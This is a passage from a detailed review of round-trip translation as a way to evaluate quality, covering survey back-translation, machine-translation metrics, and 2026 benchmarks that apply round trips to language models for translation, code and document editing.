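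Unlike in a round trip, everyone who reviews the translation reads it in the target language. Having two drafts also makes the translators' choices visible. If one translator had written *depressiv* and the other *deprimiert*, the reviewers would have had to discuss which was right, whereas a round trip could hide the difference by translating both back to the same English word.

The handbook's chapter on assessment, by Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016), describes further checks. The European Social Survey has outside verifiers check its translations for correct language and equivalence with the source. Interviews with members of the public can uncover words that the translators know but the respondents do not. In tests of a Spanish version of an American survey on sexual behaviour, some participants did not know terms that the researchers had considered unproblematic. A back-translation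 would not have revealed this, since the back-translator presumably understood the words. Once the answers are in, researchers can also test statistically whether a translated question behaves like the original.

Many researchers have not followed this advice. *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* describes back-translation as still the most popular way of checking a questionnaire. It also notes that the International Test Commission, which publishes guidelines on adapting tests, lists several shortcomings of back-translation used alone and recommends combining methods. Researchers who translate questionnaires for patients are more favourable. Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017), in *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, report a general consensus that reviewing the back-translation is an important step. In their procedure, this step comes after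 one or more forward translations and a reconciliation of the drafts, and before pilot testing. The back-translation serves to flag possible problems, and researchers do not have to rely on it alone to accept a questionnaire. Brislin used it in a similar way in 1970.

TRAPD, the team approach that the critics prefer, also has weaknesses. *Translating best practice into real practice*, which describes the translation of an English sexual health survey into four Asian languages, notes that evidence on how much TRAPD improves translation quality is still limited. Mohler and colleagues maintain that the team approach is no more expensive than the alternatives. That may be true for a large international survey, but the researchers on the sexual health survey could not pay reviewers and had trouble finding several for each language. An experiment by Epstein and colleagues (2015), which Behr and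 Hanke list, broadly supports the critics' advice. According to its title, an expert committee added value and back-translation did not.

The advice is also little help to someone who has no one to read the target language. The survey researchers have shown that a team of bilinguals can notice things a back-translation doesn't reveal, but that doesn't mean a person without such a team should ignore a back-translation containing "election campaigning".

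### How far the machine-translation results reach

The two experiments of 2005 were small. A correlation calculated from a few points is uncertain, and the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval gives these ranges:

| Experiment | Pairs of scores | BLEU correlation | F-score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five systems, four texts | 20 | −0.04 (−0.47 to 0.41) | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.83) |
| One system, six texts | 6 | −0.31 (−0.90 to 0.67) | 0.59 (−0.43 to 0.95) |

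The 20 BLEU pairs make a strong positive correlation unlikely, at least for systems and texts like these. The six pairs from the second experiment are consistent with almost any correlation. The ranges understate the uncertainty because the formula assumes independent observations, and these were not independent. All five systems translated the same four texts, Babelfish ran on Systran's software, and half the texts in the second experiment came from the first.

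All the systems also predate neural translation. Aiken and Park (2010), in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation*, suggest that the poor results may partly reflect the rule-based programs that Somers used. Zhuo and colleagues later blamed the negative findings on word copying in statistical systems, which learned from translated texts and preceded neural ones. Newer software does not necessarily fall back on literal translation as those older programs did.

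The F-score results are less damning than those for BLEU, which suggests that the choice of measure matters. The experiments used word overlap to score both the round trips and the forward translations. If BLEU scores were a poor guide to forward quality, the correlation could be low even where round trips were informative. Somers summed up his findings with a line from an anti-war song, saying round trips were good for "absolutely nothing", but then cast "one small shadow of doubt" over that conclusion. He wrote that, strictly, he had shown only that the method fails when quality is measured automatically, and he wanted to repeat the work with people rating how intelligible the translations were. Human raters would have marked down the sentence about the Russian courts in both directions, but they would still have passed "tit for tat" if they had seen only the English.

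## The case for: neural models and better comparisons

In 2010 Aiken and Park had a person rate round-trip translations, as Somers had hoped to do, and defenders of the method still cite the result. Most later arguments for the method rely on newer tools. Neural networks have replaced the older translation programs, and researchers can now compare the meanings of two sentences as well as their words.

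### Ratings by people

Aiken and Park chose ten English passages, ranging from a children's story to a paragraph on schooling in developing countries. A fluent Korean speaker translated each passage into Korean, and so did Google Translate. Google Translate then turned both Korean versions into English, and a native English speaker scored each English text for comprehension from 0 to 100. The texts from the human's Korean averaged 76.0, and the full round trips averaged 75.5. Across the ten passages, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.65. BLEU did not correlate significantly with the rater's scores for either set, which fits Somers's caution about automatic measures.

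The correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from ten passages and one rater, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.91. A bigger problem is that the "one-way" scores were for translations from Korean into English, so nobody rated the machine's Korean, which was the forward output in this round trip. Both English texts for a passage had also gone through the same Korean-to-English step, so a passage that this step handled badly would score low both times, however good the machine's Korean was.

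Aiken and Park also looked at 32 languages. Google Translate had translated 15 remarks about campus parking into each language and back, and 240 business students had rated the results. Aiken and Park compared these ratings with two earlier sets of ratings for one-way translations, which were again into English and of different sentences. The correlations were only about 0.3, and neither was statistically significant. They still thought that round trips could separate languages that Google Translate handled well, such as Dutch, from those it handled badly, such as Hindi. They agreed with Somers that the round trip of a single sentence doesn't prove that a translation is good or bad.

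### Comparing meanings instead of words

*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) reported a much larger test, which used human ratings of the right direction, the forward translation. The entries came from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation competition whose organisers collect these ratings. Google Translate translated every entrant's output back into the source language.

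One example shows why they distrusted BLEU. "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". Among 1,997 round trips, BLEU ranked this harmless paraphrase 1,947th. Two embedding-based measures, SBERT and BERTScore, placed it near the middle. SBERT compares one embedding per sentence, while BERTScore matches the sentences piece by piece and gives rarer words more weight.

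Moon and colleagues averaged each system's scores and correlated the averages with the human ratings. The table gives the mean correlation for translation from seven languages into English and from English into eight languages.

| Measure | Uses a reference | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU on the forward translation | Yes | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| YiSi-2, the best earlier reference-free measure | No | 0.58 | 0.44 |
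| Round trip with BLEU | No | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Round trip with chrF | No | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Round trip with BERTScore | No | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Changing the similarity function therefore made round trips the best reference-free measure in this comparison, though references still did better. The correlation varied widely between language pairs. With BERTScore, it was 0.97 for English to Kazakh and 0.95 for English to German, but 0.34 for English to Lithuanian and 0.07 for English to Chinese. Moon and colleagues suggest that the high correlations come from pairs where the systems differed greatly in quality. When they kept only the best few systems in each pair, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below it. Round trips were thus much more useful for distinguishing good systems from bad ones than for choosing between two good ones.

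They also varied the return step, which O'Connell and others had singled out as a weakness. They used eight systems, ranging from commercial services to a model that had barely begun training, to translate the output of the same 22 English-to-German entrants back into English.

| Similarity function | Lowest correlation with human ratings | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| chrF | 0.75 | 0.88 |
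| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| SBERT | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A weak return system changes word order and vocabulary more, which lowers BLEU scores but has little effect on SBERT scores. A mediocre return step therefore does little harm to the ranking of systems if the comparison tolerates paraphrase.

As a return system, Microsoft's service gave slightly higher correlations than Google's, although Google's scored higher on BLEU as a translator. Moon and colleagues suspect that some return systems correct translation errors. If a German translation shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", the return system may restore the full name, hiding the omission.

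Results for single sentences were far weaker. The test compared pairs of translations of the same sentence and checked whether the one with the higher round-trip score was also the one human raters preferred. The correlation is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered wrongly. With BERTScore it averaged 0.12 into English and 0.27 out of English, so about 56% and 63% of the pairs were ordered correctly. For English to German, where the correlation between systems was 0.95, the sentence-level correlation was 0.19. The task is hard even with references, since a sentence-level version of BLEU reached only 0.22 into English and 0.37 out of English.

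*Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* reports a similar weakness on 7,000 sentences from Wikipedia. A neural system had translated them into German, professional translators had rated each translation, and Google Translate translated the results back into English. The correlation with the ratings was between 0.05 and 0.08 for measures of word overlap and between 0.07 and 0.11 for four kinds of embedding. For English to Chinese it was 0.25, slightly above the competition organisers' baseline of 0.19.

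The low correlation is partly due to errors in the ratings. One German output meant roughly "Wakan Tanka is a Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka", where the English had said that traditional religious beliefs included Wakan Tanka. The translators gave it 87 out of 100, while its round-trip score was far below average, which was surely right. Such errors lower the correlation for any measure, so the round trips were probably more informative than 0.11 suggests. But the same data also showed a fault in the method. The system had left some sentences untranslated, mostly ones full of names and titles, and these got perfect round-trip scores.

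### The copying explanation

Zhuo and colleagues argue that this kind of copying, at the level of single words, explains why the early experiments failed. A statistical system could translate only words and phrases it had learned from its training texts, and it usually left unknown words unchanged. In their example, an older system leaves "reclassified" and "Biotech" in English in the middle of a German sentence. Both words lower its BLEU score against a German reference, but they match the source exactly after the return trip because the system leaves them unchanged again. A neural system writes *Biotechnologie*, which comes back as "Biotechnology" and no longer matches the source, so the better translation gets the lower round-trip score.

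To test this, they trained several versions of Moses, a standard toolkit for statistical translation, with dictionaries that held different numbers of phrases. The smaller the dictionary, the more words were unknown. Each version translated once with unknown words copied and once with them dropped. The table shows how forward and round-trip BLEU scores correlated. Pearson's correlation measures how nearly the scores lie on a straight line, and Kendall's measures only how similarly they rank the systems.

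| Direction | Pearson, copying on | Pearson, copying off | Kendall, copying on | Kendall, copying off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

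The Pearson figures show that copying alone can reverse the relationship between the two scores. The Kendall figures are much weaker. For German to English, the Kendall value of 0.20 means that the two scores ranked only about six in ten pairs of systems in the same order. The Pearson correlation was still 1.00, probably because one or two versions were far worse than the others, which were nearly tied.

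The design also made a positive result likely once copying was turned off. All the versions came from one system and differed only in dictionary size, so unknown words probably accounted for most of the difference in quality. A word dropped in the forward translation cannot be recovered on the way back, so it lowers both the forward and round-trip scores.

The experiment therefore establishes a mechanism, but it doesn't show how much of Somers's result that mechanism explains. Somers blamed word-for-word translation, and his "tit for tat" example involved both faults.

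Neural systems do copy less. Zhuo and colleagues found that about 9% of the words in a typical sentence from a neural system were copies, mostly proper names that needed no translation, against 17% to 21% for Moses. If copying were the whole problem, round trips scored with BLEU should work well on neural systems. Moon and colleagues had data on this. They compared entries from the 2012 competition, which were statistical or rule-based, with the neural entries of 2019:

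| Direction | BLEU, older systems | BLEU, neural systems | BERTScore, older systems | BERTScore, neural systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 0.26 | −0.63 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| English to German | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| German to English | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

These are correlations between round-trip scores and human ratings. With BLEU, two of the three got worse when the systems became neural. With BERTScore, all six are positive. The comparison covers only three translation directions, with 11 to 22 systems in each, but it suggests that the better similarity function improved the method more than the better translation systems did.

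### Predicting the forward score

Zhuo and colleagues went on to ask whether round trips could replace references in languages that have none. They predict the forward score from two round trips with a simple formula:

forward score (A→B) ≈ *W*₁ · score(A→B→A) + *W*₂ · score(B→A→B) + *β*

A→B→A is the ordinary round trip, from the source language to the target language and back. B→A→B starts with text in the target language. *W*₁, *W*₂ and *β* are constants the researchers estimated from languages that have references.

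They fitted the formula to one neural system, mBART50, on 380 directions between 20 languages, then tested it on new sentences. For a version of BLEU that works across writing systems, the predictions differed from the true forward score by 2.1 points on average and correlated with it at 0.94. The formula also predicted scores for two systems not used in the fitting, with an average error of about 4 points for each. The correlation was 0.96 for M2M-100, another neural system, and 0.87 for Google Translate. For mBART50 on directions between 13 languages not included in the fitting, the correlation was again 0.94.

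These figures show only how well the formula predicts BLEU, an automatic score against a reference, so any flaws in BLEU as a measure of translation quality carry over. The correlations also pool easy and hard languages. Someone who knew only that systems translate into French better than into Khmer could predict a fair part of the variation.

The results varied more within narrower groups. The correlation for mBART50 fell to 0.22 for translation from medium-resource to low-resource languages, which have progressively less translated text for training. The average error was only 1.8 points, presumably because the true scores were all low and close together. Such predictions can show that a system is poor at all these languages, but not which it handles worst. M2M-100 had a correlation of 0.69 on the same group, but only 0.51 for translation between high-resource languages, where its average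 error was nearly 9 points.

The ordinary round trip also contributed less than the reverse one. When Zhuo and colleagues correlated each separately with the forward score, they found:

| System and measure | Ordinary trip (A→B→A) | Reverse trip (B→A→B) |
|---|---|---|
| mBART50, BLEU | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| mBART50, chrF | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| mBART50, BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| M2M-100, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.95 |
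| M2M-100, chrF | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| M2M-100, BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The reverse trip ends with the translation step being tested, and the output is compared with genuine text in the target language, which serves much the same purpose as a reference. The reverse trip needs no human translations, so it is still useful to a developer who has target-language text. It doesn't help someone who wants to check a particular translation out of English or to read the text at both ends of the trip.

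The difference matters most when the task is to choose a system for one pair of languages. On news texts from the 2020 competition, Zhuo and colleagues ranked five systems in each of ten directions. Predictions from the ordinary trip had an average correlation of 0.58 with the true scores, and only 0.19 for English to Chinese. Predictions from the reverse trip had an average correlation of 0.86. On biomedical texts, even the reverse trip's average correlation was 0.47. The researchers attribute this to fitting the formula on sentences and then scoring those texts as whole documents.

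One of their experiments did use human ratings of single sentences. A formula based on ordinary round trips alone had a correlation with those ratings of 0.44 for English to German and 0.22 for Chinese to English. COMET-QE, a neural model trained on human ratings that reads the source and the translation together, reached 0.64 and 0.47. Adding the round-trip scores raised the correlations to 0.67 and 0.48. A model like COMET-QE is therefore the better tool where it works, though round trips evidently add a little information.

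### Checking entrants against one another

If copying raises the round-trip score, a competition scored by round trips would reward copying. Zhuo and colleagues propose a defence called X-Check. Every entrant's return system translates every entrant's forward output, and each entrant's final score is the average over all the return systems. This limits how much an entrant can gain from a return system that shares its forward system's tendencies.

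They tried this with three to five neural systems and added Moses systems that copied unknown words. With five neural systems and two of these copiers, the usual arrangement, in which each system translates its own output back, gave a correlation of −0.40 with the true scores and failed to identify the copiers. X-Check gave a correlation of 0.92 and identified both copiers in all four directions tested. That correlation is high partly because the copiers were much worse than the other systems. Kendall's correlation, which ignores the size of the gap, was 0.62. Without copiers, X-Check improved the results for three and four systems and made them slightly worse for five.

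X-Check is unlikely to catch an entrant that copies whole sentences. In the Wikipedia experiment, an independent return system also left untranslated sentences unchanged. Google's language-identification filter protects better against such copying.

### Lost in Translation

The benchmarks of 2026 apply round trips to general-purpose language models. LiT, by Skorobogat and colleagues, has 200 English texts: 40 research abstracts, 40 pieces of informal writing, and 120 passages that depend on features such as implication, politeness or a line of reasoning. Each text goes through eight chains of four languages each. One chain runs from Portuguese to Quechua, Spanish and Guarani before returning to English. The judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the final English text with the original.

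The table gives the percentage of texts that passed, meaning they had an MQM score of at least 80, in the results published in April 2026. It groups the chains by how much training text exists for their languages. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
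| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3 | 57.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.7 | 46.5 | 0.2 |

The collapse on the right is consistent with other evidence. For example, Qwen3-235B's developers do not list Quechua or Amharic among its supported languages. But a chain makes single translations look worse than they are. If each of the five steps had the same independent chance of ruining a text, a pass rate of 59% would mean that each step succeeded 90% of the time. A chain also cannot show which language caused a failure, and Skorobogat and colleagues recommend separate tests for each language as future work.

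The paper's main evidence that the method works, a correlation of 0.94 with LMArena, comes from simple round trips through Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, not from these chains. All seven are widely used languages with plenty of training text, so the correlation does not support the results for low-resource languages, where a substitute for references would be most useful.

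It also rests on six model variants, from three models each run with and without thinking. Six variants can be ranked in 720 ways, and six of those match a given ranking at least as closely as this one did. If the variants were independent, a match this close would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but two versions of one model are hardly independent. Even assuming independence, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.56 to 0.99.

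Questions on LMArena need not involve translation, and an answer can win because it is helpful or well laid out. The two rankings might therefore agree only because some models are better than others at most tasks.

Skorobogat and colleagues partly answer this. The same six variants' scores on a set of translated mathematics problems had a correlation of −0.09 with their LMArena ratings, and their scores on multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge had a correlation of −0.26. So the round trip seems to measure something that users value and those tests don't measure. In response to the concern about the small sample, they say that they offer the correlations only to show the direction of the contrast, and that few models have reliable ratings in many languages.

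They defend using a language model as the judge on the ground that it only has to compare two English texts. They add that the rankings barely changed with a different judge or scoring method. This is a good answer to doubts about the judge, but it leaves the intermediate translations unexamined. The models ranked much as before in a further test on idioms and other classic problem cases, but that test used the same kind of comparison between English texts.

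### M-GATE

Burkert and colleagues did more to show that the English comparison itself can be trusted. On their sample of 300 round trips, the correlation between linguists' and judges' scores was 0.78 overall and hardly varied with the intermediate language, at 0.80 for high-resource languages and 0.78 for low-resource ones such as Tigrinya and Dzongkha. Models that judge translations directly do worst in low-resource languages, so this is the best available support for the argument that a judge need only compare two English texts. The judges' scores also agreed more closely with one another than the linguists' did. On average, the judges gave models from their own maker an advantage of only 0.025 of a point on the five-point scale.

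The agreement would probably look weaker in ordinary use, where most translations are good and score near the top. Burkert and colleagues drew equal numbers of round trips from four bands of quality. They call this a stricter test than ordinary use, and it does make the judges deal with middling cases, but a wide spread of quality usually raises a correlation.

The team also had to make the test harder, because four strong models all averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 on the first version. They tried 133 new texts on one strong model in seven languages. Nearly all the numbers, dates, idioms and hypothetical statements came back intact. The texts that caused the most trouble described two people of the same sex, so a reader had to infer who "she" was. "She dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed", which omits who dismissed them. The team added 22 such texts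 and removed 22 that were easy for the strong models.

This selection tends to bias the benchmark toward errors that round trips can reveal. A text that is mistranslated but comes back unchanged counts as easy, so it may be removed.

M-GATE reports most results on the 50 hardest texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. By July 2026, the best of 82 model configurations, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, had scored 0.82, and the weakest 0.40. The averages for German, French and Portuguese were close to 0.9, while those for Fijian, Quechua and Guarani were around 0.3. Across the 29 languages, the scores correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Maltese was an exception, scoring 0.74 despite its tiny share. Burkert and colleagues point out that Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which can mean models have more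 good translations to learn from.

A valid measure of translation quality should show this pattern, so the pattern supports the method. It is not decisive, because a model with little training in Fijian will also be bad at reading Fijian, and the return step alone could therefore produce some of the gap.

M-GATE's other task gives a rough outside check on the models' command of each language. Linguists wrote sentences with and without grammatical errors, and the models had to classify them as correct or incorrect. Across models, the results correlated with the translation scores at 0.56. The GPT-5 family was among the best at translation but weak at grammar, while the Mistral models were the reverse. Low scores were expected because the linguists had chosen sentences that several other models misclassified, and spotting an error is a different skill from avoiding one. Still, a model can evidently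 preserve meaning when translating into French and back without reliably distinguishing correct French from incorrect French.

Burkert and colleagues concede that errors in the two directions might cancel. In reply they cite Aiken and Park's correlation and the 0.94 from LiT, neither of which is based on ratings of the forward translations. Moon and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues used human ratings of forward translations, which are more relevant but concern dedicated translation systems. The M-GATE team has kept all the intermediate translations, so bilingual raters could still score a sample of them and compare the results with the round-trip scores.

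## The same check on code and documents produced by language models

The comparison at the end of a round trip is easier for code than for prose, because a computer can run two programs and check whether they behave alike. Ledgers, recipes and similar documents fall between code and prose, because a computer can't run them but can split them into entries and compare those one by one. Researchers have used round trips to test language models on both code and documents of this kind.

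### Describing code and writing it again

Allamanis and colleagues use a model to turn code into an English description and back. They mark one stretch of a program file and ask the model to describe it. They then replace that stretch with the description, written as a comment, and ask the model to write the missing code. The original code is the source and the description is the forward output. The similarity function is the program's unit tests, which are small checks that code gives the right results on chosen inputs. The new code scores 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

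Because models choose their words partly at random, the researchers collect several attempts. If the model writes *m* descriptions of a stretch *x*, and then *k* new versions of the code from each, the round-trip correctness is the average

RTC(*x*) ≈ (1/*mk*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sim( *gⱼ*(*fᵢ*(*x*)), *x* )

where *fᵢ*(*x*) is the *i*-th description and *gⱼ* is the *j*-th attempt to turn it into code. Most of their experiments use three descriptions and one attempt at each.

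One example is a function that checks for repeated items within a moving window. When the window is full, the marked code lowers the count of the oldest item. Gemini Pro, a Google model, described this code in three ways. One description left out the condition that the window must be full and another was wrong, and the code written from each of them failed. The third included the condition but described discarding the oldest element, which the original code only reads. The new code removed the element but passed, because the window drops its oldest item anyway when a new one arrives. The score was therefore 1/3. A comparison of the text would have penalised the successful version, which shares little wording with the original.

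Passing the tests doesn't always mean that the description helped. A function named `is_palindrome` is easy to complete without one. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the return step with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement.", and subtract the result:

forward lift = RTC(*x*) − average sim( *g*("TODO: Implement."), *x* )

A lift near zero means that the description added nothing useful or that the code was obvious without it. A negative lift suggests that the description was confusing.

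They also limited descriptions to 128 characters. This forces a model to summarize the code and stops wordy models from gaining an advantage by including more detail. The limit also makes it harder to copy the code into the description, although a very short stretch would still fit.

The table shows their results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The standard test gives a model a human-written description and checks the code it writes. All figures are percentages. The column for the uninformative comment is the round-trip score minus the lift.

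| Model | Standard test | Round trip | With uninformative comment | Forward lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 29.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 37.6 | 18.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

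PaLM 2-S* and Gemini Nano 2 have almost the same round-trip score, but PaLM 2-S* has a higher lift. More than half of its score came from the descriptions it wrote, while Gemini Nano 2 could solve most of its successful problems without a description. A high lift shows only that the description helped the return model. A private encoding shared by the two steps would also produce a high lift.

Across the seven models, round-trip and standard scores correlated at 0.96 on HumanEval. The correlation was also 0.96 on ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. With only seven models, the approximate 95% confidence interval for HumanEval is 0.75 to 0.99, and even the low end is a strong correlation. Model size does not fully explain it, because the three PaLM models have the same number of parameters and their round-trip scores still rise with their standard scores.

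However, the standard test measures how well a model turns descriptions into code, which is the return step of this round trip. The correlation is therefore good evidence that round trips can rank models by programming ability, but much weaker evidence that they can show whether the descriptions are correct. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar result in translation, where the round trip that ended with the tested step was the better predictor.

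The round-trip scores are also far lower than the standard ones. DeepSeekCoder solved 76% of the problems from human descriptions and 40% from its own. Allamanis and colleagues say this is because HumanEval's descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which the models were not asked to supply, and because the models' descriptions introduce errors. A round trip therefore often failed because a short description left something out, even if everything in it was true.

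### How much the tests notice

The method is useful because it works on ordinary software for which nobody has written descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues applied it to 5,961 stretches of code from 58 open-source Python projects. Scores varied widely between projects, and were highest for a collection of textbook algorithms and lowest for jedi, a tool that analyses Python code. Gemini Pro's average lift was 21.5 points, compared with 7.0 for Gemini Nano 2.

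While preparing this set, the researchers deleted each candidate stretch of code and reran the project's tests. For about 40% of the candidates, the results did not change, even though the tests had run that code. They discarded these candidates because any replacement would have passed. For the remaining candidates, the tests can detect that the code is missing, but they may still overlook a subtler change. Unit tests are a better similarity function than word overlap, but they cover only the cases a programmer thought to include.

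Allamanis and colleagues also tested descriptions of edits. The model sees code before and after a change, describes the change, and then applies its own description to the old version. On 1,000 edits from code reviews, Gemini Pro reproduced the new version exactly 12.9% of the time and Gemini Nano 2 5.2%. Their BLEU scores were close, at 73.7 and 72.3, because most of the code in an edit stays the same.

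One of these edits shows why a reference isn't always better. A programmer had replaced "localhost" with "127.0.0.1", the same machine's numerical address. The reviewer's comment on the edit would normally serve as the reference, but it was about checking whether a program had finished. Gemini Pro's three descriptions all mentioned the real change and led back to the right code, but their BLEU scores against the comment were close to zero.

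The same edit also shows a limit of the round trip. One description adds that the change avoids "potential conflicts on a dual-stacked machine", meaning one that uses both the old and new internet address systems. That may be the reason for the change, but neither version of the code includes one. The return model can make the right replacement without the explanation, so a description with an invented reason would still pass.

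### Programs that stay wrong

IdentityChain, the method in *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023), starts with a human-written specification. A model writes a program from the specification, describes that program, writes another program from the description, and continues for five round trips. The method compares each program's outputs on the test inputs, including error messages, with the next program's. After the first program, it replaces the function's name with "func" so that the name cannot reveal the function's purpose.

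They call a model self-consistent on a problem if the outputs never change. A model can be self-consistent even when its first program is wrong, as long as it preserves the same error, so they also report how often the chain is both consistent and correct from the start. The table gives separate results for right and wrong first programs, calculated from these figures, on a version of HumanEval with extra tests.

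| Model | Right first programs that stayed unchanged in behaviour | Wrong first programs that stayed unchanged in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85% | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 37% | 16% |

The models that best preserved correct programs also best preserved wrong ones. An accurate description of a faulty program is a correct forward output, so these wrong programs are not strictly false passes. But they show how well consistency would work as a test of whether to trust the first program. About 25% of GPT-4's first programs were wrong, as were 16% of those that survived all five round trips.

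Min and colleagues also tested the forward output directly by having people judge whether GPT-3.5's descriptions matched the programs they described. The share of matching test outputs after one round trip correlated with those judgements at 0.46. On problems where the first program was correct, the correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for BERTScore, which compared the new description with the original specification. Round trips were therefore the best automatic measure in the comparison but only a moderate guide to any one description. Some of the disagreement with human judgements may come from the marking rules, which counted a correct description as wrong if its input-output example was wrong. A return model could follow the description and ignore the example.

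*Beyond Accuracy* covers models from 2023 and early 2024. *EVALOOOP*, a later benchmark, put 96 models through ten such loops and found that the share of correct programs fell by between 2.65 and 47.62 percentage points. The models with the best first answers were not always the most robust over repeated loops.

### Branching trips and exact answers

*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) arranges round trips in a tree. For translation, the model translates an English paragraph into French, German and Spanish and translates each version back, giving three new English paragraphs. It does the same with each new paragraph, then repeats the process once more. For code, the model rewrites a program and then reverses the change, and the researchers compare the programs' outputs on 20 inputs. The final score is based on comparing the results after three round trips with the original.

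Unlike LiT's chains of four languages, a tree can show where a failure began. In one test, Qwen-2.5-7B reduced a paragraph of 290 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40 when translating through French, while its German and Spanish versions stayed close to the original. Scores usually fell as the trips grew longer, by 24.6% for LLaMA-3.1-8B in translation and by 1.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B. In programming, however, LLaMA-3.1-70B scored higher after three round trips than after two. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model may have repaired bugs from earlier steps. Such repairs would be helpful in practice, but they could also hide earlier mistakes.

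For six models, the scores correlated above 0.8 with automatic measures from the 2024 WMT translation competition on the two language pairs that Hong and colleagues examined most closely. For Czech to Ukrainian, one model scored 44.9 and the other five scored between 95.9 and 98.1. Without the weak model, the correlation with CometKiwi, one of those measures, falls to about 0.68. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not include human ratings.

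*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) uses a task in which every step has one right answer. The model receives the code of a compression algorithm and, without running it, must work out the compressed form of a text or recover the text from its compressed form. The simplest of the four algorithms replaces repeated characters with a count, so "aaab" becomes "a, 3; b, 1". Decompressing the correct result always restores the text exactly, so comparing the restored text with the original requires no judgement.

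QwQ-32B, the strongest of the 15 models, compressed 58% of the texts correctly with this algorithm when allowed five attempts, and decompressed 53%. With arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as one number, it compressed 28% correctly and decompressed 2%. A round-trip score alone would not have shown this difference. When given the code for Huffman coding, which assigns shorter codes to more common characters, no model compressed any text correctly. The models had at most 33 billion parameters, so these results do not describe the strongest models of late 2026.

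Maveli and colleagues report that models often succeed in each direction separately but fail the combined trip. They can establish this because they know the correct compressed form, which serves as a reference answer. Compression is therefore a good way to study models' consistency, but it avoids the problem that round trips are meant to solve, which is the lack of a reference answer.

### Editing a document and undoing the edit

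DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, tests models on a more ordinary task, editing documents. People increasingly use a model's edits without checking every line. The benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, subtitles, weaving patterns and sheet music. Each set comes with pairs of instructions, one for an edit and one for its reversal.

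A model carries out the two instructions in separate sessions and never sees the original when reversing the edit. The instructions do not mention that the edit will be reversed. Laban and colleagues also exclude edits that only add material, because a model could undo those by deleting the addition. The document produced by one round trip, damaged or not, goes into the next, usually with a different edit. Ten round trips make 20 interactions. The model also receives several related documents that it doesn't need, as might happen in an office.

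One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. An edit asks the model to split it into separate files by type of expense, and the reversal asks it to merge the files in date order. A made-up ledger of four entries is enough to show how the check works:

| Date | Item | Category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Pizza | Food | $84 |
| 5 March | Train tickets | Travel | $120 |
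| 9 March | Printer paper | Supplies | $30 |
| 12 March | Snacks | Food | $25 |

The split should produce a food file with two entries and files for travel and supplies with one each. If the model omits the snacks, the merged ledger will have three entries instead of four, and the comparison will reveal the loss. If the model copies $84 as $48, the wrong amount will probably appear in the merged ledger too.

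Now suppose the model puts the train tickets in the supplies file but leaves the word "Travel" in the entry. Merging by date puts the entry back in its old place, so the merged ledger matches the original exactly. Anyone who used the separate files would find no travel costs and $150 of supplies. The round trip checks whether the entries were preserved, but it can miss a mistake in the sorting the user asked for.

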